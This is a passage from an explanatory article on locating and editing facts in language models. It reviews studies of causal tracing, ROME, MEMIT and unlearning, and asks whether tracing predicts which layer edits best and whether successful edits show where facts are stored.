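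Meng and colleagues understandably took this as confirmation, since one experiment had changed activations, the other had changed weights, and both pointed to nearly the same place. They concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores factual associations. On their project page, they add that the edits confirm the linear view, in which each memory is a rank-one slice of the weights.

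Meng and colleagues also tried editing the late site. They fine-tuned the attention weights of layer 33, near the peak of the attention effect in the traces, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model repeated the new statement when given the original prompt, but with other prompts it still called the tower a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica. They interpret this as the difference between saying a fact and knowing it. But the attention edit used constrained fine-tuning, which also generalized poorly when applied to MLP weights, so the failure may be due to the method rather than the location.

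The sweep has a similar weakness, since much of its pattern would appear no matter where the old fact was stored. A key taken from "Space" can't distinguish the Space Needle from the Space Shuttle, so the edit should affect other subjects too. The edit should fail on reworded questions if the key comes from "of", because that key depends on the wording. The last token of the name avoids both problems. The best depth, like the peak in the traces, may only reflect when attention assembles the name and carries information to the end of the prompt. The middle layers would then be a good place to insert information about a subject even if the original fact came from somewhere else.

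Meng and colleagues conjectured that any fact "could be equivalently stored in any one of the middle MLP layers". They based this on an earlier finding that exchanging the order of a transformer's layers changes its behavior very little. On this view, layer 18 is just a representative of the middle layers. This is a more modest localist claim than saying that each fact has its own layer, and it also limits what we can learn from the sweep. If every middle layer can take a new fact, a successful edit in one of them doesn't reveal which of them held the old one.

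### Spreading an edit over several layers

If several layers recall a fact together, it makes sense to edit them together. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues did this with MEMIT, which can also write thousands of facts at once. They traced GPT-J with and without its MLP layers severed at the last subject token. The gap between the two traces was large up to layer 8, so they chose to edit layers 3 to 8.

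For each new fact, MEMIT first searches for a change to the residual stream at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then works upwards through the layers. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Because each edit alters what the later layers receive, MEMIT recomputes the keys and the remaining change after every step. The update for one layer is

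$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, the columns of $R$ are the changes in output that this layer should supply, and $C_0$ is the Wikipedia estimate of $C$ multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force any new fact to be exact. It balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones, and a larger weight protects the old ones more.

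After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had an overall score of 85.8, with 98.9 for rewrites, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for neighborhoods. ROME, applied one fact at a time, scored 50.3. It did well up to about ten edits but was getting worse by 32. Fine-tuning scored 67.6 but left the model unable to write normal text. Some of ROME's decline probably came from faults in its original code. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J with each version, and the original code scored 57.5 while the corrected code scored 80.2. With only a few edits, ROME generalized to paraphrases better than MEMIT, probably because it fits each new key-value pair exactly.

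Most later editing methods still treat the MLP output matrix as a linear associative memory, according to *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025). Some also project the update onto directions that the keys of existing knowledge don't use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applies MEMIT's formula to diffusion models, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes rank-one edits to classification networks. The algebra works for any matrix that maps one vector to another, whether or not the matrix contains facts.

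The algebra doesn't determine which layers to edit. MEMIT usually edits the layer with the strongest effect in the severed trace and the layers just before it. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) objected in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* that this choice is based only on the last layer of the range. They edited GPT-2 models' judgments of statements such as "Sunglasses block sun", trying several ranges of layers and keys from the subject, the verb and the object. In GPT-2 XL, the best settings improved on standard MEMIT by 4.58 and 1.99 points on two datasets, on an accuracy measure from 0 to 100.

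## Does causal tracing predict which layer edits best?

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, causal tracing effects peak in nearly the same middle layers of GPT-2 XL where ROME edits work best. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing and editing also agree for single facts. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knows, they found the layer where the tracing effect peaked. ROME and MEMIT usually edit this model in layers 4 to 9 (counting from 1), but for many facts the effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits in layers 4 to 9 generally succeed for those facts too, which is unexpected if the peak shows where a fact is stored.

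The spread of the peaks depends partly on the method. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of several neighboring layers at once, and near either end of the network this window contains fewer layers. With windows of ten, the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, so layer 5 is more likely to show the larger effect. Narrower windows move many of the peaks toward the ends of the network. A peak is therefore only a rough indication of depth, and the main experiment uses the size of the effect at each layer instead.

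### Tracing and editing the same fact

The facts came from about a tenth of CounterFact. To ensure there was something to locate, the team kept only facts for which the true answer appeared in the first 36 tokens of GPT-J's continuation. About a third passed, leaving the 652. The team then used ROME to replace each true answer with a false one, for example changing the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. They made each edit separately at nine of the model's 28 layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28.

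Every combination of a fact and a layer then has two numbers. One is a version of the rewrite score that measures how much of the possible improvement the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 gains 0.4 of a possible 0.8, so it scores 0.5. The other number is the tracing effect at that layer, which is the share of the probability removed by the noise that returns after restoring the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers. The team used the highest value over all prompt tokens.

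Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, were slightly harder to rewrite at that layer. If tracing shows where to edit, they should have been easier. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues also asked how well one could predict the rewrite score from the layer, from the tracing effect, or from both. They measured this with $R^2$, the share of the variance that a prediction explains:

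$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{average})^2}$$

Suppose two edits at one layer score 1.0 and 0.8, and two at another layer score 0.2 and 0. Without knowing an edit's layer, the best guess for its score is the overall average, 0.5, which gives a total squared error of 0.68 across the four edits. Guessing each layer's average instead, 0.9 or 0.1, reduces the total to 0.04. Knowing the layer removes 94% of the squared error, so $R^2$ is 0.94.

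The real figures for GPT-J were 94.7% for the layer alone, 1.6% for the tracing effect alone and 94.8% for both together. The combined prediction gained only a tenth of a percentage point over the layer alone, even though it could give the tracing effect a different weight at each layer. On average, predictions differed from the actual score by 0.02 when based on the layer and by 0.21 when based on the tracing effect.

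### Why the averages can still agree

This result doesn't contradict the averages that Meng and colleagues reported. Here is a made-up case with two facts and three layers.

| | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Edit success, either fact | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

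The average tracing effect and the average edit success both peak at layer 6. But the trace for A peaks at layer 3 and the trace for B peaks at layer 9, and editing either fact at that layer would work less well than editing it at layer 6. Comparing averages can't distinguish this case from one in which every fact is easiest to edit at the layer where its trace peaks.

Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, which is also where ROME works best on average. But they point out that this match between tracing and editing is also based on averages, and that testing individual facts would give better evidence.

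### Making editing more like tracing

ROME's task may be too different from causal tracing for tracing to predict which layer edits best. Tracing recovers the right answer after noise has garbled the subject, whereas ROME writes in a wrong answer while the subject is intact. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four more editing problems, some closer to tracing. They also added three editors: MEMIT, which spread each edit over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The five-layer edits could cover the same layers that a five-layer trace restores.

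The first number in each cell below is the percentage of the variance in rewrite scores that the choice of layer explains. The second is how many percentage points the tracing effect adds. The goals refer to the prompt about the university in Madrid.

| Problem | Goal of the edit | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" probable | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 |
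| Tracing reversal | Bring out the answer the model gives when the name is noisy | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" improbable | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" probable although the name is noisy | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 |

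The erasure row is probably the most surprising. Tracing added at most 0.3 points there, even though knowing where a fact is stored would seem to matter more for suppressing it than for overwriting it. Editing five layers instead of one didn't strengthen the relationship between tracing results and editing success either.

Tracing helped most in fact forcing, which has little practical use but closely resembles tracing, since both start from a noisy name and try to recover the right answer. With fine-tuning, tracing raised the share of variance explained by about 3 percentage points, which is about 9% of the variance that the choice of layer had left unexplained (30% to 37% of the total). The noisy input seems to be the reason, since amplification also aims for the right answer but shows a much weaker link. Tracing therefore gives some information about where an intervention will repair a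 corrupted prompt. Even in fact forcing, however, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose one.

### Is there anything left to predict?

The main result has a weakness because nearly every edit succeeded. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so differences in success are weak evidence of where the facts were stored.

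This ceiling also makes the 94.7% figure less impressive. Eight of the nine layers have almost the same average score, so nearly all of the variance that the choice of layer explains must come from the ninth, layer 28, which is the model's last. ROME is bound to fail there because it changes what an MLP layer adds to the stream at the subject's last token, and no attention remains after the last layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt. Whether an edit is made at layer 28 therefore predicts ROME's rewrite score very well, but this doesn't help anyone choose among the other eight layers.

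The objection isn't decisive, because ROME's rewrite score isn't the only evidence. Other measures of the same edits have much more room to vary. For the paraphrase score, the layer explains only 27.9% of the variance and tracing adds 2.4 points, which leaves about 70% unexplained. For the neighborhood score, the layer explains 1.1% and tracing adds 0.5 points. These gains also don't show that tracing identifies the right layers, because $R^2$ rises whether the relationship is positive or negative. For the average of the three scores, the relationship was slightly negative at most layers, so facts with larger tracing effects were a little harder to edit well.

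With weaker editors, the choice of layer also leaves some variance in edit success for tracing to explain. In error injection, the layer leaves 24% of the variance unexplained for single-layer fine-tuning and 32% for MEMIT, and tracing accounts for almost none of it. In tracing reversal with single-layer fine-tuning, the layer explains only 6.7% of the variance, yet tracing adds nothing.

Results were similar with another model and another dataset. In GPT-2 XL, the team edited 14 of the 48 layers for error injection and fact forcing, and tracing added at most about 2 points of explained variance, again in fact forcing. On zsRE, the older set of factual questions, the choice of layer explained 79.5% of the variance in ROME's rewrite scores, while tracing alone explained 4.2% and had almost no relationship with the scores at individual layers. In GPT-J, the tracing effect at the subject's last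 token, the one that ROME edits, didn't correlate positively with edit success at any layer. When the team switched off MLP outputs at the subject's tokens instead of restoring them, the size of the damage didn't predict edit success either.

Facts might also be so spread out that every layer holds part of them, so an edit at any layer would affect them. To check this, Hase and colleagues selected 74 facts with concentrated traces, where at most three layers besides the peak had at least half of the peak effect. For these facts, the choice of edit layer explained 92.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite scores, and tracing added 0.2 percentage points. This test has the same ceiling as the main one, but the team reports much the same results as before with other editing methods and editing problems.

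The ceiling explains why the headline figures are so extreme, but tracing is still a poor guide to editing single facts. Much of the unexplained variance may be unpredictable. For instance, the paraphrases in CounterFact begin with unrelated text, which could affect the result of an edit in ways that no measure of location would capture.

The traces may also be unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traces a few reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL. Among three sentences about the Eiffel Tower that should end in "Paris", the strongest layer was 16 for one, 12 for another and 20 for the third. For two sentences about the Space Needle, it was 18 and 14. These few examples were meant to demonstrate a software tool, but if they are typical, a single trace depends more on the particular sentence than on the fact, and shouldn't be expected to predict how well an edit carries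 over to other wordings. This explains less about the rewrite score, because Hase and colleagues used the same prompt for the trace and the edit.

Once their analysis accounts for the layer, it compares different facts at the same layer, but someone choosing which layer to edit needs to compare different layers for the same fact. Some facts may be harder to rewrite at any layer, and this could hide a modest link between a fact's causal trace and the best layer for editing it.

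### How much could a separate layer for each fact gain?

One way to judge what this gap could conceal is to try every layer for each fact and see which works best. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) did this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B on five datasets, using the corrected version of ROME. They then compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all facts at the single layer with the best average, which they call a golden layer.

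On CounterFact, editing each fact at its own best layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 100% in all three models, while editing every fact at one fixed layer gave 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in Llama 2 and 100% in Gemma 3. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset of long biographical texts, where the fixed layer scored 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 89.0% and 93.0% for each fact's best layer.

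These gaps are upper limits on what choosing a layer for each fact could gain. They somewhat overstate the possible gain, because the best of many results, picked after the fact, is partly luck. On most of these datasets, even a perfect tracing method would have gained little over one well-chosen layer. This is partly a ceiling effect again, since an easy edit succeeds at many layers. On WikiBio a good method could make a real difference, but Datta and colleagues didn't test whether each fact's own trace would find the right layer.

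The fixed layer can be chosen without using the facts one wants to edit. Datta and colleagues chose it using about a tenth of each dataset and tested it on the rest, with little loss. A layer chosen on one dataset also usually worked about as well on another, with an average difference in rewrite accuracy of 1.8 points. The good layers varied more between models than between datasets, so which layers are good seems to depend more on the network and the editing method than on the particular fact.

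Which layer is best to edit also depends on the measure. For GPT-2 XL on zsRE, editing layer 19 (counting from 0) gave the highest rewrite accuracy, layer 17 was best for rephrased questions, and layer 29 was best for questions that require a further step of reasoning from the new fact. Editing layer 47, the last one, best preserved unrelated answers, presumably because ROME edits there have almost no effect. Hase and colleagues found a similar conflict in GPT-J. They had the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject and checked how much less probable these descriptions became after an edit. Later layers were generally better by this measure, while earlier layers were better by most of the others.

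### Choosing one layer for all facts

When people use causal tracing to choose where to edit, they usually average the traces of many facts and pick one layer or range of layers for all of them, rather than tracing each fact before editing it. The results on single facts don't settle whether this works, and the evidence from 2026 studies is mixed.

Datta and colleagues compared the layer chosen by averaged tracing with randomly chosen layers and with the choice of a new method, Layer Gradient Analysis. For each layer $L$, the new method computes

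$$\text{score}(L) = \sum_i g_{i,L}^{\text{old}} \cdot g_{i,L}^{\text{new}}$$

where $i$ runs over a sample of facts. The two gradients show how changes to the layer's weights would affect the model's error on the old answer and on the new one. The score is high when the layer has a strong influence on both answers and the two gradients point in similar directions. Because the formula includes the new answer, it measures how suitable a layer is for the edit, which isn't the same as where the old fact is.

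The table shows percentages on zsRE. Locality is the share of unrelated predictions that stayed the same, and portability is accuracy on questions that require a step of reasoning from the new fact. The random figures are averages over three layers.

| Model | Choice of layer | Rewrite | Rephrase | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 85.39 | 59.16 | 97.01 | 47.84 |
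| GPT-2 XL | Tracing | 96.65 | 74.67 | 96.08 | 48.37 |
| GPT-2 XL | Gradients | 98.51 | 81.51 | 95.43 | 47.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | Random | 95.76 | 81.15 | 98.85 | 56.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | Tracing | 95.87 | 88.59 | 99.23 | 58.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | Gradients | 96.25 | 89.88 | 99.27 | 59.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Random | 81.97 | 76.92 | 79.88 | 44.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Tracing | 85.81 | 70.41 | 94.21 | 49.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gradients | 95.35 | 87.96 | 77.36 | 51.98 |

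Averaged over the four measures, the traced layer beat the random ones in every model, by 2 to 7 points. Averaged tracing is therefore of some use for choosing a layer, although three random layers are a weak baseline. The gradient method beat the traced layer by 1 to 3 points. On WikiBio, the traced layer's rewrite accuracy was about 69% in GPT-2 XL and 68% in Gemma 3, which is 14 and 17 points below the best fixed layer. So averaged tracing doesn't reliably find the best layer either.

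The gradient method doesn't always outperform causal tracing. On WikiRecent, a dataset of recent facts, the traced layer scored a tenth of a point higher in Llama 2. An older gradient method, SaLEM, had an overall score of 49.4 on WikiBio in GPT-2 XL, compared with 71.7 for tracing.

Park and Jo compared averaged traces with averaged edit success across the whole depth of the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. They moved a MEMIT edit through the network in blocks of four layers and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the layers in the same order. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Two other ways of locating recall agreed closely with the traces in both models, so inaccurate traces don't explain the low correlation in Dream. In that model, the tracing effect declines after the early-to-middle layers, while edits keep working over a much wider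 range of layers.

The rank correlation of 0.98 for LLaDA is impressive, but it compares two smooth curves. Neighboring blocks share three of their four layers, and any two curves that rise and fall at similar depths will correlate highly. The traces and the edits also used different sets of facts, so the correlation can't show that a particular fact is easiest to edit where its own trace is strongest. The average tracing effect can also be strongest at a token that isn't the best one to edit. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, it was strongest at the first token of the subject, yet edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last token and 62% of the time at the first.

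Two studies of models that process more than text report that tracing helped. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced spoken versions of factual prompts in Qwen2-Audio, which combines an audio encoder with a language model. For each part of the model and each of two word positions, they then edited the three layers with the strongest effects. They concluded that layers and positions with stronger effects make better targets. Their scores support this for word positions in the audio encoder. The first word of the subject had the stronger tracing effect there, and edits using it scored 72 to 73, compared with 68 to 71 for the last word.

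The evidence on layers is weaker. In two of the four comparisons, the layer with the strongest tracing effect gave the best edits of the three layers tested, and in the other two it gave the worst. For the last word of the subject in the language model, the score was 56.47 for the layer with the strongest effect, 57.63 for the second and 63.88 for the third. Chung and colleagues report no edits to layers with weak tracing effects, so their study can't show that those with strong effects are better to edit.

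Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a limited comparison in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used an additional network to produce weight changes for a model that answers questions about pictures. (Their table names the model as Gemma 3, but its baseline figures match the paper's figures for InternVL3.5 elsewhere.) When they edited the layers with the strongest traces, the model answered 75.01% of logically related questions correctly, compared with 70.90% when they edited the last three layers. But the model preserved fewer of its answers to unrelated questions about the same picture, 17.43% compared with 19.83%. The last three layers are an easy baseline to beat, so a block of untraced middle layers would have been a better control.

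Gu's team also chose layers separately for each input, picking the MLP layers in the later half of the network that most increase the probability of the new answer. This raised accuracy on related questions to 76.25%, only 1.24 points more than using the same traced layers for every input. The gain is some evidence that choosing layers separately for each fact can help, but not that tracing can identify which layers to choose, since the team selected layers that already favor the new answer rather than tracing the source of the old one.

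Many editing methods still choose layers by averaged tracing effects. *Moir* edits the block of neighboring layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to rules. In GPT-J, averaged traces peak in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions of a rule and in layers 13 to 15 for concrete instances of it, so the method edits the two ranges separately.

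Other studies take a range of layers from earlier work. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) uses layers 4 to 8 for every fact in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Park and Jo tried every block of four layers in the same two models and found that edits worked best on the original prompts and paraphrases when made in layers 1 to 4 of Llama and 7 to 10 of Qwen.

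Causal tracing is slow because it runs the model again for each state it restores. Gu and colleagues put the time at about nine and a half minutes per example in their setting. In some of Datta and colleagues' tests, tracing took about as long as editing at every layer and keeping the best one.

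## If an edit works, does that show where the fact was stored?

To show that a fact is stored in a particular layer, researchers often edit that layer and check whether the model's answer changes. If rewriting one MLP matrix changes the model's answer for the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, it seems natural to conclude that the matrix stored the old location. Hase and colleagues list many studies that support claims about location this way, including the work on knowledge neurons and ROME.

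A successful edit shows where a fact was stored only if the same edit would have failed elsewhere. Suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time in a layer that holds the fact and 96% of the time in a layer that doesn't. A success then multiplies the odds that the fact was in the edited layer by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. These rates are made up, but ROME's average scores at most layers of GPT-J are about as close together.

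Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit alone doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence for location is stronger, whether the effect requires editing that particular component, or whether editing another would work just as well. Wang and Veitch add that "localization" can mean different things. In the weakest sense, a behavior is localized wherever an edit can change it, so a successful edit proves localization by definition. But to monitor a model by watching only a few components, one would need to know that the behavior can't change without those components changing, and a successful edit doesn't show that.

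### How an edit can override a fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that edits work in so many layers because a strong enough addition to the residual stream can outweigh the contributions of earlier and later layers.

Here is a made-up example, in which three groups of layers contribute to the scores of two words.

| | Seattle | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 1 | 1 |
| Middle layers | 5 | 1 |
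| Late layers | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 3 |
| Total after an edit to the early layers | 8 | 13 |
| Total without the middle layers | 3 | 2 |

If these are the only two words, a lead of 5 points gives "Seattle" a probability of 99.3%. An edit that makes the early layers add another 10 points to "Paris" gives "Paris" 99.3% instead. Yet the early layers contributed almost nothing to the original answer, and the middle layers still add their 5 points to "Seattle". Removing the middle layers' contribution, which is the nearest thing to a stored fact in this example, leaves "Seattle" ahead with 73%. So whether an intervention changes the answer doesn't show where the fact was stored here.

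A real ROME edit is less direct, because its effect passes through many later layers before reaching the word scores. But ROME's search for an output vector doesn't limit that vector to what the layer normally contributes.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. They find this puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. They cite evidence that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream. (Meng and colleagues relied on a contrary finding when they conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable.) One possible explanation is that ROME computes a new output vector for whichever layer it edits, so the layers don't have to be interchangeable. A vector that works in layer 5 may be useless in layer 20, but the search can find a different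 one there. This remains a guess, since Hase and colleagues left the question to future work.

### The best edit at random places

Wang and Veitch describe an edit that was not good evidence of location, though it appeared to be. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, using 817 questions that people tend to get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to predict from the head's output whether an answer is truthful. They then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

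The earlier study's intervention adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output, based on the average difference between truthful and untruthful answers. Wang and Veitch compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Intervening on the selected heads led to a much higher combined score for truthful and informative answers (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while intervening on random heads often had no noticeable effect. This comparison with random heads seemed to show that the 16 selected heads were special.

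They then looked for the best possible intervention at each set of heads. They trained the model to prefer truthful answers, but allowed it to change each layer only by adding

$$(a \cdot o)\, W b$$

to the stream. Here $o$ is the combined output of the layer's heads, $W$ is the matrix that writes this output to the stream, and $a$ and $b$ are the vectors to be learned. To confine an edit to certain heads, they set the entries of $b$ for all other heads to zero. At the 16 selected heads, the best edit worked about as well as the same training applied to all heads. At random sets of heads, it often worked just as well.

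The first comparison was misleading because the choice of heads and the intervention came from the same activations. If a head's output hardly differs between truthful and untruthful answers, the average difference is mostly noise, and adding it has little effect. A different intervention at that head might still work.

Sixteen heads might be enough to make a model do anything, so Wang and Veitch tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of training all heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. However, only $b$ is limited to one head in these edits. Because $a$ can draw on every head in the layer, the strength of the edit may depend on information from all 32. The probed heads still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rate given answers.

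These numbers don't apply directly to facts in MLP layers. Truthfulness is a general tendency, so an edit can push all answers in roughly the same direction. An edit to a fact has to change the model's location for the Space Needle without changing its location for the Louvre, and a randomly chosen component may not distinguish the two. So we can't assume that a few random neurons would be as good a place for a new fact as any others.

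The lesson about crude and optimized edits does apply here. ROME optimizes its edit by searching for the best output vector, and it succeeds in nearly every layer. The knowledge-neuron edit follows a fixed recipe, so although it fails at random neurons, a better edit might work there.

### Edits through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe another way an intervention can succeed in the wrong place. They studied interventions that copy a layer's activations from one run to another along a single direction and leave the rest of the layer's activity unchanged.

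Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input $x$, the hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also contains the number but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but has no effect because it is always zero.

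The hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$ when the input is 1 and $(5, 0, 5)$ when it is 5. We can copy activity from the second run into the first, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$. This adds 2 to each of the first two units, raising their average from 0.5 to 2.5, the average in the second run. The hidden units become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the intervention did not change the third unit, which normally carries the number. The information came from the disconnected first unit and reached the output through the dormant second unit.

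Real MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 XL, the second matrix turns 6,400 neuron activations into 1,600 outputs, so at least 4,800 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Activity in these dimensions can still differ between prompts about the Eiffel Tower and prompts about the Colosseum.

Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in an MLP layer along which copying activity from a prompt about the Colosseum would make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This often worked, but the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. Copying the layer's entire activity also had almost no effect. If the layer had been supplying the city, copying all of its activity should have worked at least as well as copying one direction.

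They then connected this to ROME. A rank-one edit changes the matrix $W$ to $W + ab^\top$, so for neuron activations $x$ it adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output. The vector $b$ determines when the edit takes effect and $a$ determines what it adds. An intervention that removes activity along a direction $v$ changes the output by

$$-(v \cdot x)\, W v$$

which has the same form. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found directions $v$ that closely reproduced the effect of ROME edits. Without the disconnected part of $v$, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The intervention thus recognizes the subject from neuron activity that the original matrix discards.

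This explains how a rank-one edit can insert a new answer into a layer that never held the old one. The edit needs only neuron activity that identifies the subject and an output that later layers turn into the new answer. In a separate task with names, the team found effective directions even after replacing the MLP weights with random numbers, which can't contain anything the model learned.

But the match is closest in the layers just above layer 18, the one ROME normally edits in this model, and the team didn't check whether other facts that should change with the edited one also changed. Makelov and colleagues don't consider such edits defective, because an edit is meant to change the model. They think the mistake is to infer from a successful edit that the fact was in the edited layer.

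Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They show that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects correct explanations. In the toy network, copying the third unit from the run on 5 gives an output of 5. But part of that unit's direction counts as disconnected, because some combinations of changes to the second and third units cancel out. Copying the unit without this part gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would label even the unit that carries the number an illusion.

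They also find the experimental evidence weak. In the task with names, the suspect direction in an MLP layer changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the choice of name is too coarse a measure. The same intervention closed 46.7% of the gap between the two names' scores, so a few such components together could change the answer.

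The first objection is sound, so the near-zero rewrite scores can't by themselves show that ROME uses a spurious pathway. But the objection doesn't explain why copying the whole layer's activity had so little effect on facts. It also doesn't justify concluding from a successful edit that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Even if every direction found this way reflects something real about the network, a rank-one edit can still use information about the subject that the layer previously ignored.

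### Does the right location make an erasure last?

So far, success has meant that the model gives a new answer right after the edit. Location may matter more when the goal is to remove information permanently, which researchers call unlearning. A model that no longer gives out a person's phone number may still contain it, and further training may bring it back.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In their main experiment, they changed the sports that the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes, for example from basketball to baseball. They used ordinary fine-tuning restricted to certain components, and compared several ways of choosing those components, including causal tracing and looking for "fact lookup" layers. These are the MLP layers around which a probe rapidly gets better at identifying an athlete's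 sport from the model's activations. Both methods used the same number of trainable weights.

After the edits, the team asked the models about the athletes in a multiple-choice format that it hadn't used in training. Models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than models edited by the other methods, by more than 40 percentage points. The team then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten answers came back in models whose edits were guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% in models edited in the lookup layers. Probes applied to the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing could still detect the original sport almost perfectly.

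This is good evidence that location can matter. The conclusions also held against controls that used randomly chosen MLP layers or all MLP layers together. But the relearning result comes from only one of the tasks. When the team had changed every athlete in a sport, relearning was too easy, because a model retrained on half the athletes can guess that the other half play the same sport. On CounterFact, relearning couldn't undo any method's edits, so the test didn't separate the methods. The probe result is also partly circular, because the team chose the lookup layers using probes for the same property.

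Even a lasting edit doesn't prove that the lookup layers stored the facts. Everything later in the network depends on what these layers add to the stream, so changing them affects the answer in every question format. An edit that made the model mistake one athlete for another would do the same, wherever the model stored their sports. The experiment does show that an edit early in the path of recall affects more of the ways to retrieve a fact than an edit near the output.

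*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) tests whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights. The researchers built a benchmark of hundreds of concepts, each encoded by a "concept vector" they had found in the weights of one of two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. But the benchmark includes only concepts with an identifiable vector, so it can't show how common such concepts are.

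By contrast, in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on methods that confine unlearning to selected weights. They concluded that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work, which contradicts the assumption behind these methods.

### A test with a known answer

The difficulty in all these studies is that nobody knows where the model stored the information. If an attribution method were used to define the right answer, testing another method against it would only show whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location before the model learned the facts.

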